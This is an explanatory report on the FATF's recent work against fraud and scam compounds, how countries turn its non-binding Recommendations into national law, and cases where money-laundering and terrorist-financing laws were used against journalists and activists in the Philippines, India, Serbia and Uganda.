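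In July 2026 the FATF's Asia-Pacific regional body, the APG, published a study of scam hubs that use trafficked workers. According to the APG's *New report exposes links between cyber scam hubs and human trafficking* (2026), the study contains indicators for governments, banks and frontline workers. Bank employees who once looked only for the proceeds of fraud now also have a reason to look for signs that the fraudster is being held captive.

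### The campaign against fraud

Fraud has also been on the list since 2003, though most countries had covered it earlier. In November 2023 the FATF, Interpol and the Egmont Group published a study of online fraud with risk indicators, which CMS's *FATF/Interpol/Egmont Group* (2023) summarises. In February 2026 the FATF's plenary approved another paper on the subject and committed the organisation to focusing on fraud "over the next few years" (FATF, 2026).

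Ministers endorsed this direction on 17 April 2026. According to the FATF, their declaration promised to fight fraud with all the existing tools against money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing, and to study organised scam centres and the misuse of companies and artificial intelligence. They did not create an offence, and the FATF presents the campaign as a use of its forty Recommendations, which it says already give countries the tools they need.

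The United Kingdom took over the presidency on 1 July and launched a two-year plan the same day. *FATF President Unveils New Roadmap to Combat $500bn Fraud Epidemic*, an article by the compliance company Alessa, gives the timetable: evidence until October 2026, recommendations by February 2027 and implementation until June 2028. The recommendations will cover how the FATF can extend its existing tools, according to FinTech Global's *FATF declares war on $500bn global fraud epidemic*. They could therefore lead to new duties, but the FATF has not yet proposed any.

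The case for giving fraud priority is strong. When the British presidency began, the FATF (2026) noted that nearly 90 per cent of the evaluations in the last round had identified fraud as a major source of criminal money. The estimates of its cost are much weaker. In February the FATF cited an industry group's figure of $1 trillion lost to scams in one year, but by July it was using nearly $500 billion for 2024-2025. Losses are unlikely to have halved so quickly, and Thomson has said that about 70 per cent of scam victims do not report the crime, so neither total could show whether the campaign is working.

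The British plan also promotes information sharing, including between private companies. This would help detect a gang that spreads its accounts over twelve banks, each of which sees only a small part of the money. Sharing would also make mistakes more serious. If one bank wrongly suspects a customer and tells the others, he may be unable to open an account anywhere, and the rule against tipping off may prevent anyone from telling him why. In June 2026 the FATF approved an overview of how countries combine such sharing with data protection.

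Britain too will soon face questions from FATF assessors about fraud, which has become the country's most common crime. The assessors plan to visit in June 2027, and the plenary is due to adopt their report in 2028, according to RUSI's *Opening the Door*.

### New duties and new emphasis

The studies and declarations on these crimes have changed governments' formal duties very little. The table separates changes in what the FATF requires of states from work that only gives a subject more attention:

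| Crime | What the FATF requires of states | What has changed only the emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental crime | A range of offences must be predicate offences (2003), under a clarified definition (2021) | Studies of the wildlife trade (2020) and environmental crime (2021) |
| Human trafficking and migrant smuggling | A range of offences must be predicate offences (2003) | Studies in 2018, 2022 and 2026 |
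| Child sexual exploitation | A range of offences must be predicate offences (2003) | Study of online exploitation (2025) |
| Fraud | A range of offences must be predicate offences (2003) | Studies in 2023 and 2026, ministerial declaration and British plan (2026) |

Two other rule changes help against fraud. In 2025 the FATF revised Recommendation 16, on payment information, and it expects the revision to help combat fraud in particular. It has also strengthened its standards on recovering criminal assets, and approved new guidance on them in October 2025. Both changes apply to the proceeds of every predicate offence, so they will also help governments pursue tax evaders and illegal loggers.

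### The report on scam compounds

Scam compounds are sites, often guarded, from which criminal groups run online fraud on an industrial scale. Recruiters lure many of the people who carry out the scams abroad with false job offers, and the operators then hold them through debt, confinement and violence. The October 2026 plenary approved a report on the money behind these compounds, and The Tribune's *New landmark report from FATF calls for global action* describes the report. Criminals force an estimated 120,000 people to carry out scams in Myanmar alone, and the compounds have targeted people from more than 100 jurisdictions.

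The report traces the money from the victim's payment to the point where the criminals spend it or move it abroad. According to CNA's *Organised crime groups move billions through crypto, global financial crime watchdog warns*, virtual assets are a central laundering channel, and only 51 of the 149 jurisdictions assessed by April 2026 were largely compliant with the FATF's rules on them, so the October plenary also launched a review of countries with large virtual-asset sectors.

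These cases are difficult for a system that relies on suspicion reports because there is little time to act. The first 24 to 72 hours after a scam are critical for freezing the money, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anti-Money Laundering Watchdog FATF Targets Scam Compounds*. Victims in Thailand take 20 hours on average to notice a scam, which would leave 4 to 52 hours for the victim to reach her bank and for her bank to reach the next one, possibly in another country.

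The FATF found that countries are better at tracing payments than at stopping scams earlier. It now also wants them to act against false advertisements, recruitment, malicious websites and suspicious phone numbers, and to have banks share information with technology and telecommunications companies. This could prevent more harm than further improving bank reporting, because victims would never make the payment.

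It would also take the FATF's work further beyond finance. The report asks governments to involve social media and telephone companies, but it does not require these companies to check customers or report suspicions, and the FATF's standards do not impose those duties merely because scammers use their services. If voluntary cooperation fails, members may want to extend the standards to them. Members did this with lawyers and estate agents after deciding that launderers were using their services, and the same argument could apply to a company that sells advertisements to scammers.

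Raids alone have not solved the problem. Operators have responded to enforcement by moving to smaller sites, including rented flats, coffee shops and moving vehicles. The FATF therefore recommends pursuing the leaders, recruiters and suppliers instead of concentrating on buildings.

### The demands on Myanmar

Myanmar is on the black list because it did not complete its action plan on controls against money laundering and terrorist financing. FATF's *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* (19 June 2026) lists two remaining items: better analysis by the financial intelligence unit, and money laundering investigations and prosecutions that reflect the country's risks.

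The FATF added a separate passage on fraud, calling on Myanmar to deal with the illicit money from "fraud and cyber scam threats" with due regard for trafficking victims. Thomson said at his press conference that the FATF strengthened the statement in October and warned of escalation if progress remained inadequate.

According to the June statement, Myanmar stays on the list until it completes the action plan, which does not include closing the compounds. A government could in theory complete both items while some compounds remained open. In practice, it would be hard to show that prosecutions reflected Myanmar's risks without cases against the people who run the scams.

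The FATF has been slow to carry out its threat of countermeasures against Myanmar. After an October 2025 deadline passed, it gave the country until February 2026, according to FIAU's *FATF Public Statements* (2025), a notice from Malta's financial intelligence unit. It then extended the deadline to June, according to a notice from Hong Kong's Security Bureau (2026), and later to October. 蕃新聞's *FATF啟動虛擬資產重點審查 2027年6月起公布結果、灰名單減至18國* (2026) reports that the deadline is now February 2027.

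These postponements may be consistent with the warnings, which apply only if Myanmar makes no further progress. In June the FATF credited Myanmar with more international investigations and more confiscated property. But this condition lets the country avoid countermeasures indefinitely by making small improvements.

Some governments want to ease the pressure on Myanmar. *Japan pushes to remove Myanmar from global financial watchdog's blacklist* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes officials who believe removal would help business and the country's recovery. At least one other large Asian country reportedly agreed. The plenary kept Myanmar on the blacklist that day, and Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) confirms that Myanmar still faces extra checks but not countermeasures. Militias allied with the military-backed government run some of the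 scam centres, so the people best placed to close them may not want to.

Countermeasures would also hurt people who have nothing to do with scams. Analysts quoted in Myanmar Now's *Myanmar faces toughest financial sanctions as progress on money laundering stalls* warn that the measures could further isolate Myanmar from the financial system. The FATF has asked governments not to disrupt remittances or humanitarian aid, but foreign banks may refuse these payments anyway.

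Cambodia has a similar problem and is on neither list. The Diplomat's *FATF is Behind the Curve on Cambodia's Cyber-scam Compounds* (2025) criticised the FATF for not publicly recognising the danger there, although an evaluation had found weak casino controls in 2017 and scams were producing billions of dollars a year. The FATF could add demands about scams to its public statement on Myanmar because Myanmar was already listed for other failings. It has no such statement on Cambodia, so the pressure it puts on each country does not reliably reflect where the most fraud takes place.

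### Lighter checks where the risk is low

The FATF has also tried to reduce some of the burden. Full identity checks can shut poor people who have no passport or proof of address out of ordinary financial services, so that they have to keep and send their money in cash. In 2019 ministers promised to promote financial inclusion, which means giving such people access to these services. The February 2025 amendment on simplified checks made part of that promise a duty. The FATF also updated its guidance, and in June 2026 it admitted the Alliance for Financial Inclusion, a network of central banks and regulators from 83 developing economies, as an observer.

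The British presidency wants authorities and banks to "reduce activity where risks are lower". According to The Tribune, regulators and companies are to draft a policy statement at a forum in Dallas on 1 and 2 December 2026, supporting a "reinterpretation" of how they should apply the risk-based approach. The humanitarian exemption and the tailored assessments for low-capacity countries also limit the system's side effects.

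These measures lighten the controls for some customers and countries, but none removes a crime from the list or exempts any type of business from its duties. Banks may also be slow to use the lighter checks because they fear their regulators.

The campaign against fraud makes that more likely. Suppose a bank lets market traders open accounts with only a phone number and a photograph, provided that no account receives more than $300 a month. This helps a vegetable seller who has no passport, but it also helps a gang that needs to receive $60,000 from scam victims, because the gang can pay 200 people to open accounts for it. The bank could require passports from everyone, but it would lose the vegetable seller. It could instead look for accounts that receive $300 from a stranger and empty within minutes. She could then keep her account, but the bank would have to watch every small account more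 closely.

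## How recommendations that bind no one become national law

Under the *Financial Action Task Force Mandate (2012-2020)*, the FATF's member countries commit to "endorse and implement" the Recommendations, but each government decides how. Lawyers call this step transposition. The method a government uses determines how much its parliament can change:

| Route | Example | What the national parliament can do |
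|---|---|---|
| Ordinary act | Pakistan in 2020, South Africa in 2022 | Amend or reject any clause |
| EU directive | The EU's money-laundering directives since 1991 | Choose how to reach results that the EU has already set |
| EU regulation | The EU regulation of 2024 | Very little, because the text applies directly |
| Regulations made by a minister | The British regulations of 2017 | Reject the whole text, but not amend it |
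| Reference to an FATF list | The British rule on high-risk countries since 2024 | Nothing when the list changes, unless it changes the rule itself |

### The European Union's directives and regulation

The European Community adopted its first money-laundering directive in 1991, a year after the FATF issued its first Recommendations. The third directive, in 2005, incorporated the FATF's 2003 revision, and the fourth, in 2015, incorporated the 2012 revision. Each member state then wrote its own law, so a company with branches in six countries had to follow six versions of the rules.

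In May 2024 the EU adopted a regulation that will replace much of this national law and apply directly to banks and other covered businesses from July 2027. Elected members of the European Parliament negotiated the text with national governments, but national parliaments will no longer be able to adjust most of the rules on customer checks.

The regulation also contains rules that the FATF does not require. It bans businesses from accepting more than €10,000 in cash, and from 2029 it will place anti-money-laundering duties on professional football clubs.

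### The British rule that followed the FATF's lists

British firms must apply stricter checks to customers and transactions connected with high-risk countries. From 2021 a schedule to the regulations named these countries, and the Treasury had updated it eight times by the end of 2023 to match the FATF's lists. Each update took effect at once but needed Parliament's approval afterwards.

In 2024 the Treasury deleted the schedule. The regulations now referred instead to the FATF's black and grey lists "as they have effect from time to time", which a 2023 act had expressly allowed. This simplified the process, according to Tax Journal's *Money laundering high risk list streamlined*, because the UK had always kept to the FATF's lists.

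When the FATF put Monaco on the grey list that June, a London solicitor with a client established there had to apply the stricter checks, even though no British minister had signed anything and Parliament had not voted on Monaco. Little scrutiny was probably lost, because in its earlier votes Parliament had only approved copies of the FATF's decisions.

But the British rule was stricter than the FATF's policy on grey-listed countries. In 2026 the government proposed to make enhanced due diligence compulsory only for countries on the black list. Comsure's *UK set to remove mandatory enhanced due diligence for FATF grey listed* reports that a House of Commons committee debated the draft on 3 June, along with £178 million in savings. ICAEW's *Parliament approves AML reform package* reports that Parliament approved the package. The change took effect on 30 June, according to Zeng of the data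 company LSEG.

Monaco was still on the grey list that day, but the solicitor could now decide for herself how risky her client was. Britain had chosen the stricter rule itself, so it could drop it without the FATF's approval.

### Pakistan's joint sitting in 2020

Pakistan has no seat in the FATF and takes part through the regional Asia/Pacific Group. The FATF put it on the grey list in June 2018. A year later the International Monetary Fund approved a $6 billion loan, and the measures Pakistan needed to get off the list were among the programme's benchmarks. The IMF considers such benchmarks when it decides whether to release the next instalment, so Pakistan's government had a second reason to legislate.

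On 29 July 2020 Pakistan's National Assembly passed two bills, one on carrying out UN sanctions and one amending the Anti-Terrorism Act. The Senate passed both the next day. On 24 August the assembly passed two more bills, one to strengthen the money-laundering law and one to regulate Islamic charitable endowments in Islamabad. The Senate, where the opposition had a majority, rejected both on 25 August.

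On 16 September the Senate also rejected a bill to let investigators of terrorist financing intercept communications and search computer systems with a court's permission. That same day the government took all three rejected bills to a joint sitting of the two houses. The assembly had 342 seats and the Senate 104, so a government with a majority in the larger house could hope to outvote the smaller one. The government won an early vote by 200 to 190, the opposition walked out, and the joint sitting passed the bills. Opposition members complained that they had too little chance to speak.

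Under Recommendation 31, countries should give investigators powers of this kind, so the requirement came from the FATF. The government also faced an FATF review in October. The Senate's rejections are not clear evidence of careful scrutiny, because the two sides were fighting over changes to the country's anti-corruption law at the time, and each accused the other of using the FATF bills as leverage.

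But members of parliament had only hours between the Senate's rejection of the surveillance bill and its final passage, too little time to consider how long investigators should be able to intercept someone's calls. Pakistan stayed on the grey list for two more years because its action plans required results as well as laws.

### South Africa's omnibus act of 2022

South Africa is a member of the FATF. The country's evaluation, published in October 2021, found serious failings, and the government had about a year to fix the worst of them. The finance minister introduced the General Laws (Anti-Money Laundering and Combating Terrorism Financing) Amendment Bill on 29 August 2022. It amended five acts, covering trusts, non-profit organisations, the financial intelligence unit, companies and financial regulation. President Cyril Ramaphosa signed it in late December.

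The bill would have made every non-profit organisation register with the state. Charities objected during the public hearings, and the National Assembly's finance committee narrowed the duty to those that send donations or provide services outside South Africa. The narrower duty was closer than the government's draft to the risk-based approach the FATF had asked for since 2016. Türkiye's parliament, by contrast, had kept the rules for the whole sector in Law 7262.

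The FATF put South Africa on the grey list anyway in February 2023. The new act had closed many of the legal gaps, but the action plan mostly called for the authorities to show results, such as more investigations of serious money laundering. South Africa left the list in October 2025, according to the FATF.

Without the act, South Africa would almost certainly have been listed, and would have found it harder to get off the list. But a few more weeks of parliamentary debate in 2022 would probably not have changed the decision the following February.

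### Iran's two conventions

Iran resisted for much longer. In June 2016 it agreed with the FATF on an action plan that included joining two United Nations treaties, the 1999 convention on terrorist financing and the Palermo Convention against organised crime. The plan expired in January 2018. Iran's parliament approved the terrorist-financing convention that December, according to Tabnak's *Law on joining the CFT convention ratified* (2025). The bill then sat for years with the Expediency Council, which settles disputes between parliament and the Guardian Council, a body that vets legislation. In February 2020 the FATF called for full countermeasures.

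Iran's law exempts groups "attempting to end foreign occupation, colonialism and racism" from its terrorist-financing offence. Opponents of the conventions feared that joining them would threaten Iran's support for armed groups such as Hezbollah and its methods of getting around sanctions. Mojtaba Zonouri, a member of parliament quoted in Iran International's *Iran MP moves to block joining UN terror-financing convention*, said that joining the terrorist-financing convention while Iran had to get around sanctions would be "like putting a rope around our own necks".

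Iran's Expediency Council finally approved the Palermo Convention, with conditions, in May 2025, after three plenary sessions and five sessions of a joint commission, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran's Expediency Council conditionally approves Palermo Convention* (2025). On 1 October it conditionally approved the UN convention against terrorist financing after four sessions and further commission meetings, according to Iran International's *Iran agrees to conditionally join UN convention against terror financing* (2025).

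Iran attached ten reservations to the two treaties. A reservation is a statement by which a country excludes or changes the effect of part of a treaty for itself. The six on terrorist financing appear in the United Nations' *International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism* (2025), the official notice that Iran had joined on 29 October. Some are unremarkable. For instance, Iran does not accept that other countries can take disputes to the International Court of Justice, and the convention itself allows states to opt out of that. Two go much further:

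- Iran will carry out the convention "within the framework of its Constitution and domestic laws".
- Iran's Supreme National Security Council will decide which groups are terrorist, and Article 6 of the convention cannot limit this right.

Under Article 6, no political, religious or similar cause can justify the acts the convention covers. Suppose a charity in Tehran collects money for an armed group that shoots civilians abroad and says it is fighting an occupation. Under the convention, the people who knowingly collect the money commit a crime. Under Iran's reservation, whether they commit a crime depends on whether the council has named the group. If it has not, an Iranian bank may not have to report the money, even if it knows where the money is going.

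The FATF had already called the Palermo reservations "overly broad" on 24 October 2025, five days before Iran joined the second convention with similar reservations. In February 2026 it said the same about the reservations to both treaties. The October 2026 plenary repeated that several of them were too broad, according to *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA. The plenary acknowledged Iran's new framework for receiving foreign requests to freeze assets. But it now also called on Iran to change its primary legislation and remove any exceptions to its terrorist-financing offence that conflict with the FATF's standards.

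Other governments have reached similar conclusions under treaty law. In July 2026 the European Union objected to Iran's reservations to the Palermo Convention, in a statement circulated by the United Nations (2026). It called the reservation subjecting the treaty to Iranian law "of unlimited scope and undefined character". It also objected that Iran would decide case by case whether to extradite suspects and help foreign investigators. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, Finland objected to the Palermo reservations the same month and to Iran's reservations to the terrorist financing convention on 29 October, during the FATF's plenary.

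The EU added that its objection did not prevent the convention from entering into force between itself and Iran, so the binding treaty left the EU with little more than a written protest. The FATF's standards are not binding, but they come with countermeasures that can cut a country's banks off from foreign branches and partners.

Iran's financial intelligence unit has described the talks more favourably. Radio Farda's *افاِیتیاف* reports that, after the February plenary, the unit said the FATF had rejected its defence of five of the ten reservations and had raised eight of the 24 remaining action-plan items to "partly accepted". Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *فاتف": تقدم محدود في ملف إيران مع إبقائها على القائمة السوداء* adds that 11 of 39 members supported Iran. The FATF has not confirmed a vote, and the figure seems to come from the Iranian side.

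Even if it is right, it would not have helped much, because removing a country from the list takes consensus, just as adding one does.

### Canadian lawyers

A Canadian court narrowed the rules. The FATF extended its standards to lawyers in 2003 because they often handle clients' money when a house or company changes hands. Canadian regulations required lawyers handling such transactions to verify their clients' identities and keep records. Officials from the financial intelligence unit could enter law offices without a warrant to check and copy the records.

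In February 2015 the Supreme Court of Canada struck down these rules as they applied to lawyers, in *Canada (Attorney General) v. Federation of Law Societies of Canada*. It found that the searches the rules allowed did not adequately protect confidential communications between lawyers and clients, and so breached the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. A majority also held that the state cannot impose duties on lawyers that undermine their commitment to their clients' causes. The rules did this, in the majority's view, by requiring lawyers to collect more information than they needed for their work and keep it where the state could access it.

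Under the ruling, Parliament could still apply money-laundering rules to lawyers if it added better safeguards. The law societies already had rules of their own, including a limit of 7,500 Canadian dollars on the cash a lawyer could accept from a client in most cases. The FATF's evaluators nevertheless called the exclusion of lawyers a "significant loophole" in 2016.

Canada has never been on the grey list. Its gap was far smaller than Iran's and its other controls were much better, so the different treatment is not in itself unfair. But it means a Canadian judge could apply the constitution without putting the country's banks at risk, while a judge in a country close to being listed might not feel able to do so.

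### The charge of policy laundering

Critics call it policy laundering when officials agree with colleagues abroad on a rule that their own parliament might resist, then present it at home as an international obligation. This hides the policy's domestic origin, much as money laundering hides the origin of dirty money. The researcher Gus Hosein wrote about the practice in 2004. A year later, Privacy International, Statewatch and the American Civil Liberties Union started a joint project on it, and Ben Hayes applied the term to the FATF in 2012.

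The FATF's structure makes this possible. Finance ministries usually send the delegates and often draft the bills. Under the 2012 mandate, even the plenary's "open" sessions admit only members, regional bodies and observers. The FATF does not publish who argued for what, so a voter cannot find out whether her government proposed a rule, accepted it reluctantly or tried to stop it. De Vido writes in her commentary on the mandate that such informal bodies have proved effective "although lacking transparency and accountability".

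Governments can approve a non-binding text quickly. The Council of the European Union approved the FATF's ministerial declaration by a written procedure that began on 7 April 2026 and ended on the morning of 9 April, with every delegation in favour. That speed is reasonable for such a text, but the declaration also set the FATF's priorities for the coming years. Any new standards that result will reach national parliaments with the ministers' approval.

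Consultation is a real check on the FATF. Consultations before the 2012 revision, for example, helped to limit the new category of tax crimes to serious ones. The FATF's mandate also calls for it to consult businesses and civil society. But the process favours organisations with staff who read FATF drafts, such as banks with compliance departments, over the banks' customers.

The consensus rule is a weaker defence than it looks. Any member can block a standard, but this also supports the critics, because a minister who tells parliament that the FATF requires a bill belongs to a government that could have blocked the requirement. The rule also doesn't protect the well over a hundred countries without a seat. Pakistan's officials had no vote in the plenary, so they could hardly have used it to launder a policy. The stronger criticism in Pakistan's case is that the country had to adopt rules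 that others had written.

Parliaments' freedom to amend is the best answer, and South Africa's committee used it well. But that freedom depends on how a recommendation becomes law. The British Parliament cannot amend regulations made by a minister, and it does not vote at all when the FATF changes a list that the law refers to. The freedom also depends on how much pressure the country can withstand. Iran's institutions debated the conventions for years and attached the conditions they wanted, but the FATF kept the countermeasures in place. It had good reason here, since the conditions allowed Iran to exempt the groups it funds, but a government with a better objection would face the same kind of pressure.

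### How to measure scrutiny

The charge would be easier to judge with figures on how parliaments handle these laws. Researchers could record the days between a bill's introduction and its final vote, the hours it spent in committee, the number of outside witnesses, and the amendments that members proposed and passed. They would need to compare each bill with others of similar length from the same parliament, since three weeks may be a rush in one country and normal in another.

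Nobody appears to have done this across countries. Morse's research on listed countries measures how fast governments adopted the laws but not how closely anyone read them.

Even good figures on delays and amendments would need careful reading. Iran joined the terrorist-financing convention almost seven years after its parliament approved it, but the process was deadlocked for much of that time. In other countries, ministers may change a bill to settle objections before they introduce it, so it passes without amendment. Amendments can also make a law harsher.

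A more direct test would compare each clause of a bill with the Recommendation it is supposed to carry out. If a government says that the FATF requires a bill but some of its clauses have no basis in the standards, someone in that country wanted them. The test would have identified universal registration in South Africa's draft and the British checks on grey-listed countries. It would not identify a rule that a government had first persuaded the FATF to adopt, because that rule would match the standard. Researchers would need the plenary's records to find such rules.

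## Terrorist-financing and money-laundering laws used against journalists, activists and opposition groups

A law can fully comply with the FATF's Recommendations and still help a government silence its critics. Authorities in the Philippines, India, Serbia, Uganda and Russia have used their powers over financial activity against journalists, activists or political opponents.

The FATF's role in these cases varies. The table labels its link to each case "shown" if official documents or testimony connect the government's action to the FATF's demands, "argued" if someone only claims or infers the connection, and "absent" if the case only involves the kind of law that the FATF promotes.

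| Target | Law | Government's stated ground | Outcome | Link to the FATF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines: journalist Frenchie Mae Cumpio and church worker Marielle Domequil | Terrorism Financing Prevention and Suppression Act of 2012, section 8(ii) | They gave cash and ammunition to communist rebels | Convicted in January 2026, appeal pending | Shown for the wider campaign of prosecutions, argued for this case |
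| India: Amnesty India | Foreign-funding and money-laundering acts | It brought in foreign money through companies to get around the funding rules | Closed its offices in 2020, laundering complaint filed in 2022 | Argued |
| India: the news site NewsClick | Unlawful Activities (Prevention) Act | It took Chinese money to spread propaganda | Supreme Court freed the editor in 2024 without ruling on the charges | Absent |
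| Serbia: 57 people and organisations | Money-laundering act, article 73 | Routine work on financial crime | No known charges | Argued |
| Uganda: lawyer Nicholas Opiyo | Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2013 | He received $340,000 that he knew to be criminal | Prosecutors dropped the case in 2021 | Argued |
| Russia: Alexei Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation | Laundering article of the criminal code | Its funds included criminal money | A court banned the foundation as extremist in 2021 | Absent |

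### The Philippines: more prosecutions to leave the grey list

The Philippine government has fought communist rebels for more than fifty years, and officials have long accused left-wing activists of being rebels, a practice known as red-tagging. The country made terrorist financing a crime in 2012. In 2019 the FATF's regional body found that the authorities had not prosecuted anyone for it, according to Human Rights Watch's *Philippines* (2025).

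The FATF put the country on its grey list in June 2021, with an eight-item action plan. In one item, it asked for more money-laundering prosecutions "in line with risk". In the next, it asked for "an increase in the identification, investigation and prosecution" of terrorist-financing cases, without the phrase about risk. It also told the government to deal with non-profits without disrupting their legitimate work.

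The number of terrorist-financing cases then rose from 14 in 2023 to 66 in 2024, according to IBON's *PH exits FATF grey list*. IBON is a research group that opposes the prosecutions, but officials have confirmed that the number of cases mattered to them. At a Senate budget hearing in August 2024, Senator Grace Poe asked the Anti-Money Laundering Council, the country's financial intelligence unit, what was still missing. The council replied in part, "We need to file more terrorism financing cases until the end of this cycle", meaning that same month. Poe asked whether it was just a matter of how many cases they filed, and the council said that only the numbers remained.

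The transcript comes from the Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism, or PCIJ (2025), which also obtained a confidential police memorandum. In it, police requested a file on Myrna Zapanta, a 66-year-old retiree who sometimes volunteers for a church council, and cited "Project Exit the Greylist" as a reference. Police filed six terrorist-financing complaints against her, all of which she denies.

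The testimony and the memorandum show that officials wanted more cases to satisfy the FATF, but not that they knew the cases were weak. Some cases convinced judges, who in 2024 convicted people linked to violent extremist groups in the south. But according to Human Rights Watch, most of the other cases concerned alleged links to the communists, and many relied on statements from supposed former rebels.

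Nicolas Torre, the police general in charge of the investigations, told PCIJ that the number of cases was not the only measure and that dismissed cases did not count. Excluding dismissed cases would be a good safeguard if courts ruled quickly. In May 2024, prosecutors charged the Community Empowerment Resource Network (CERNET), an aid organisation in Cebu, over an alleged payment of 135,000 pesos (about $2,200) to the rebels. Human Rights Watch's *Philippine Court Clears Group of Terrorism Financing Charges* (2026) reports that a court dismissed the case as "insufficiently charged" in May 2026. The FATF had already removed the Philippines from the grey list in February 2025, so the dismissal came too late to affect the count.

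When the FATF (2025) removed the Philippines from its grey list, it encouraged the government to keep applying its measures appropriately, "particularly the identification and prosecution of TF cases", and not to disrupt legitimate non-profits. The FATF therefore knew that the measures could harm such groups. But the Philippines had already secured its removal, and the wording did not accuse the government of anything.

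### The conviction of Frenchie Mae Cumpio

Cumpio ran a news website in Tacloban and read the news on local radio, where she reported on alleged abuses by the police and army. Police arrested her and Domequil in February 2020 and accused them of possessing a handgun and a grenade. Prosecutors added the financing charge on 13 October 2021, according to the Inquirer, four months after the grey-listing.

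On 22 January 2026 the judge acquitted both women of the weapons charges and convicted them of financing terrorism. She sentenced them to 12 to 18 years in prison, according to Associated Press' *Philippine court convicts journalist of terror financing charge* (2026). The court found that on a single day in March 2019 they had delivered 100,000 pesos (about $1,700), ammunition and flags to the rebels, Tempo's *‘Tacloban 5’ case* reports. Both deny it. Ernesto Torres, of the government's anti-insurgency task force, said they were convicted "for financing a terrorist organization — plain and simple".

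A higher court, the Court of Appeals, had already considered much of the same story in a separate case. In October 2025 it refused to let the Anti-Money Laundering Council confiscate 557,360 pesos that police had seized in the raid. The council's database contained no suspicious transaction by either woman, and the court found no evidence beyond the allegations of two witnesses, according to Bulatlat's *CA declares no legal basis for civil forfeiture case vs red-tagged journalist* (2025).

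The council lost another forfeiture bid in April 2026. The judges said that the two witnesses' accounts called for "extreme caution", according to Inquirer's *CA stops AMLC bid to forfeit P.5M seized from ‘terror financing’ convicts*. A month earlier, the trial court had found the prosecution's witnesses credible and confirmed the conviction.

The two results are legally compatible, because the Court of Appeals also relied on the rule that confiscation requires the state to have first designated a person as a terrorist, or had a court do so. Still, it is hard to be confident in the conviction when a higher court has found so little support for the account behind it. Lawyers for the two women appealed the conviction to the same Court of Appeals on 3 August 2026, according to Bulatlat's *Cumpio, Domequil appeal financing terrorism conviction to higher court* (2026).

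No document ties Cumpio's prosecution to the grey list. Police had arrested her sixteen months before the listing, so the listing cannot explain why they chose her. The financing charge's timing suggests a link, but prosecutors might have added it anyway as the weapons case dragged on.

### India: foreign donations, Amnesty and NewsClick

India has controlled foreign donations by law since 1976, long before it joined the FATF in 2010. Under the current act, which also dates from 2010, an organisation needs the home ministry's permission to accept them. The ministry has rejected 56 per cent of licence applications since 2010, according to The Wire's summary of a report that a coalition of non-profits wrote for the FATF's assessors. Parliament tightened the act in September 2020. One change barred licence holders from passing foreign money to other groups, so a large charity in Delhi could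 no longer use a foreign grant to support a village organisation.

That same month the Enforcement Directorate, which investigates money laundering, froze the accounts of Amnesty International's Indian branch. The government said that Amnesty in Britain had sent money to Indian companies and labelled it as investment because the ministry had refused the branch permission to take donations. Amnesty said that it had complied with the law and that the freeze was a reprisal for its reports on police conduct in Delhi and on Kashmir. The branch could not pay its staff and closed before any court had ruled on the accusation. The directorate filed its laundering complaint almost two years later.

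In October 2023 Delhi police searched the homes of dozens of journalists connected with NewsClick, a news site critical of the Indian government, and arrested its editor, Prabir Purkayastha, under an anti-terrorism law, the Unlawful Activities (Prevention) Act. They accused the site of taking Chinese money, through an American businessman, to undermine India's sovereignty. NewsClick denied this. In May 2024 the Supreme Court declared the arrest illegal because the police had not given Purkayastha the grounds for it in writing, and ordered his release after more than seven months in jail.

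The FATF was evaluating India during this period, and its assessors visited in November 2023. According to Amnesty International's *Misuse of FATF standards to undermine civil society groups in India*, Amnesty and seven other groups had been asking the FATF since September to have the assessors meet a more varied set of organisations, and in February 2024 it replied that there was not enough time. That reason was fair by the time of the groups' last letter, three months after the visit, but it did not apply in September, when the visit was still two months away.

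In its September 2024 report, the FATF praised India's laws overall but rated the country only partially compliant with Recommendation 8, its standard on non-profits. ICNL's *Financial Action Task Force (FATF) Findings* (2024) notes that the FATF criticised India for burdening non-profits without taking a risk-based, targeted approach.

According to Amnesty International's *India* (2024), the FATF called on the Indian government to stop harassing civil society unnecessarily. The summary in FATF's *India's measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2024) is milder. It calls for "a risk-based and educative approach" to non-profits and, in the same sentence, for India to complete more money-laundering and terrorist-financing trials.

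Amnesty argues that India exploited the FATF's standards to pass and apply these laws. The foreign-funding rules partly support this, since governments can present them as a defence against terrorist financing. But India already controlled foreign donations thirteen years before the FATF existed. The only link between the NewsClick arrests and the FATF evaluation is that the arrests came a month before the assessors arrived, and jailing an editor seems unlikely to have helped India with them.

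### Serbia: a request for bank records

In July 2020 Serbia's financial intelligence unit asked banks for the transactions since the start of 2019 of 20 people and 37 organisations. The list included investigative journalists, human rights lawyers and election monitors, many of them known for exposing corruption. The unit relied on article 73 of the money-laundering act, which lets it demand data from banks when it suspects laundering or terrorist financing. It did not freeze any assets or charge anyone, and officials called the request routine.

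A single suspicion is unlikely to have covered all 57. To learn how terrorists might misuse Serbian non-profits, as Recommendation 8 requires, the unit could have started with the groups that send money to conflict zones, and it would not have needed to examine reporters' personal bank accounts. UN human rights experts publicly criticised the request that November.

The grey list does not explain the request either, because Serbia had left it in June 2019, a year earlier. Moneyval, the Council of Europe's evaluation body, would assess the country next, and a request aimed at the government's critics could only count against it under Recommendation 8. The FATF's standards therefore gave Serbia the power to make the request, and perhaps an excuse, but no reason to target these people.

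### Uganda: frozen accounts before an election

Uganda went on the grey list in February 2020. That December, weeks before a general election, its financial intelligence unit froze the accounts of several non-profits on suspicion of terrorist financing. The non-profits included the Uganda National NGO Forum and the Uganda Women's Network, which both worked on the election. The authorities lifted the freeze after the vote, and no terrorism trial followed.

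On 22 December, security officers arrested Nicholas Opiyo, one of the country's best-known human rights lawyers. Prosecutors charged him with laundering $340,000 paid into the account of his organisation, Chapter Four. The organisation said the money was a lawful grant for its work. A court released him on bail after eight days, and prosecutors withdrew the charge in September 2021 without a trial.

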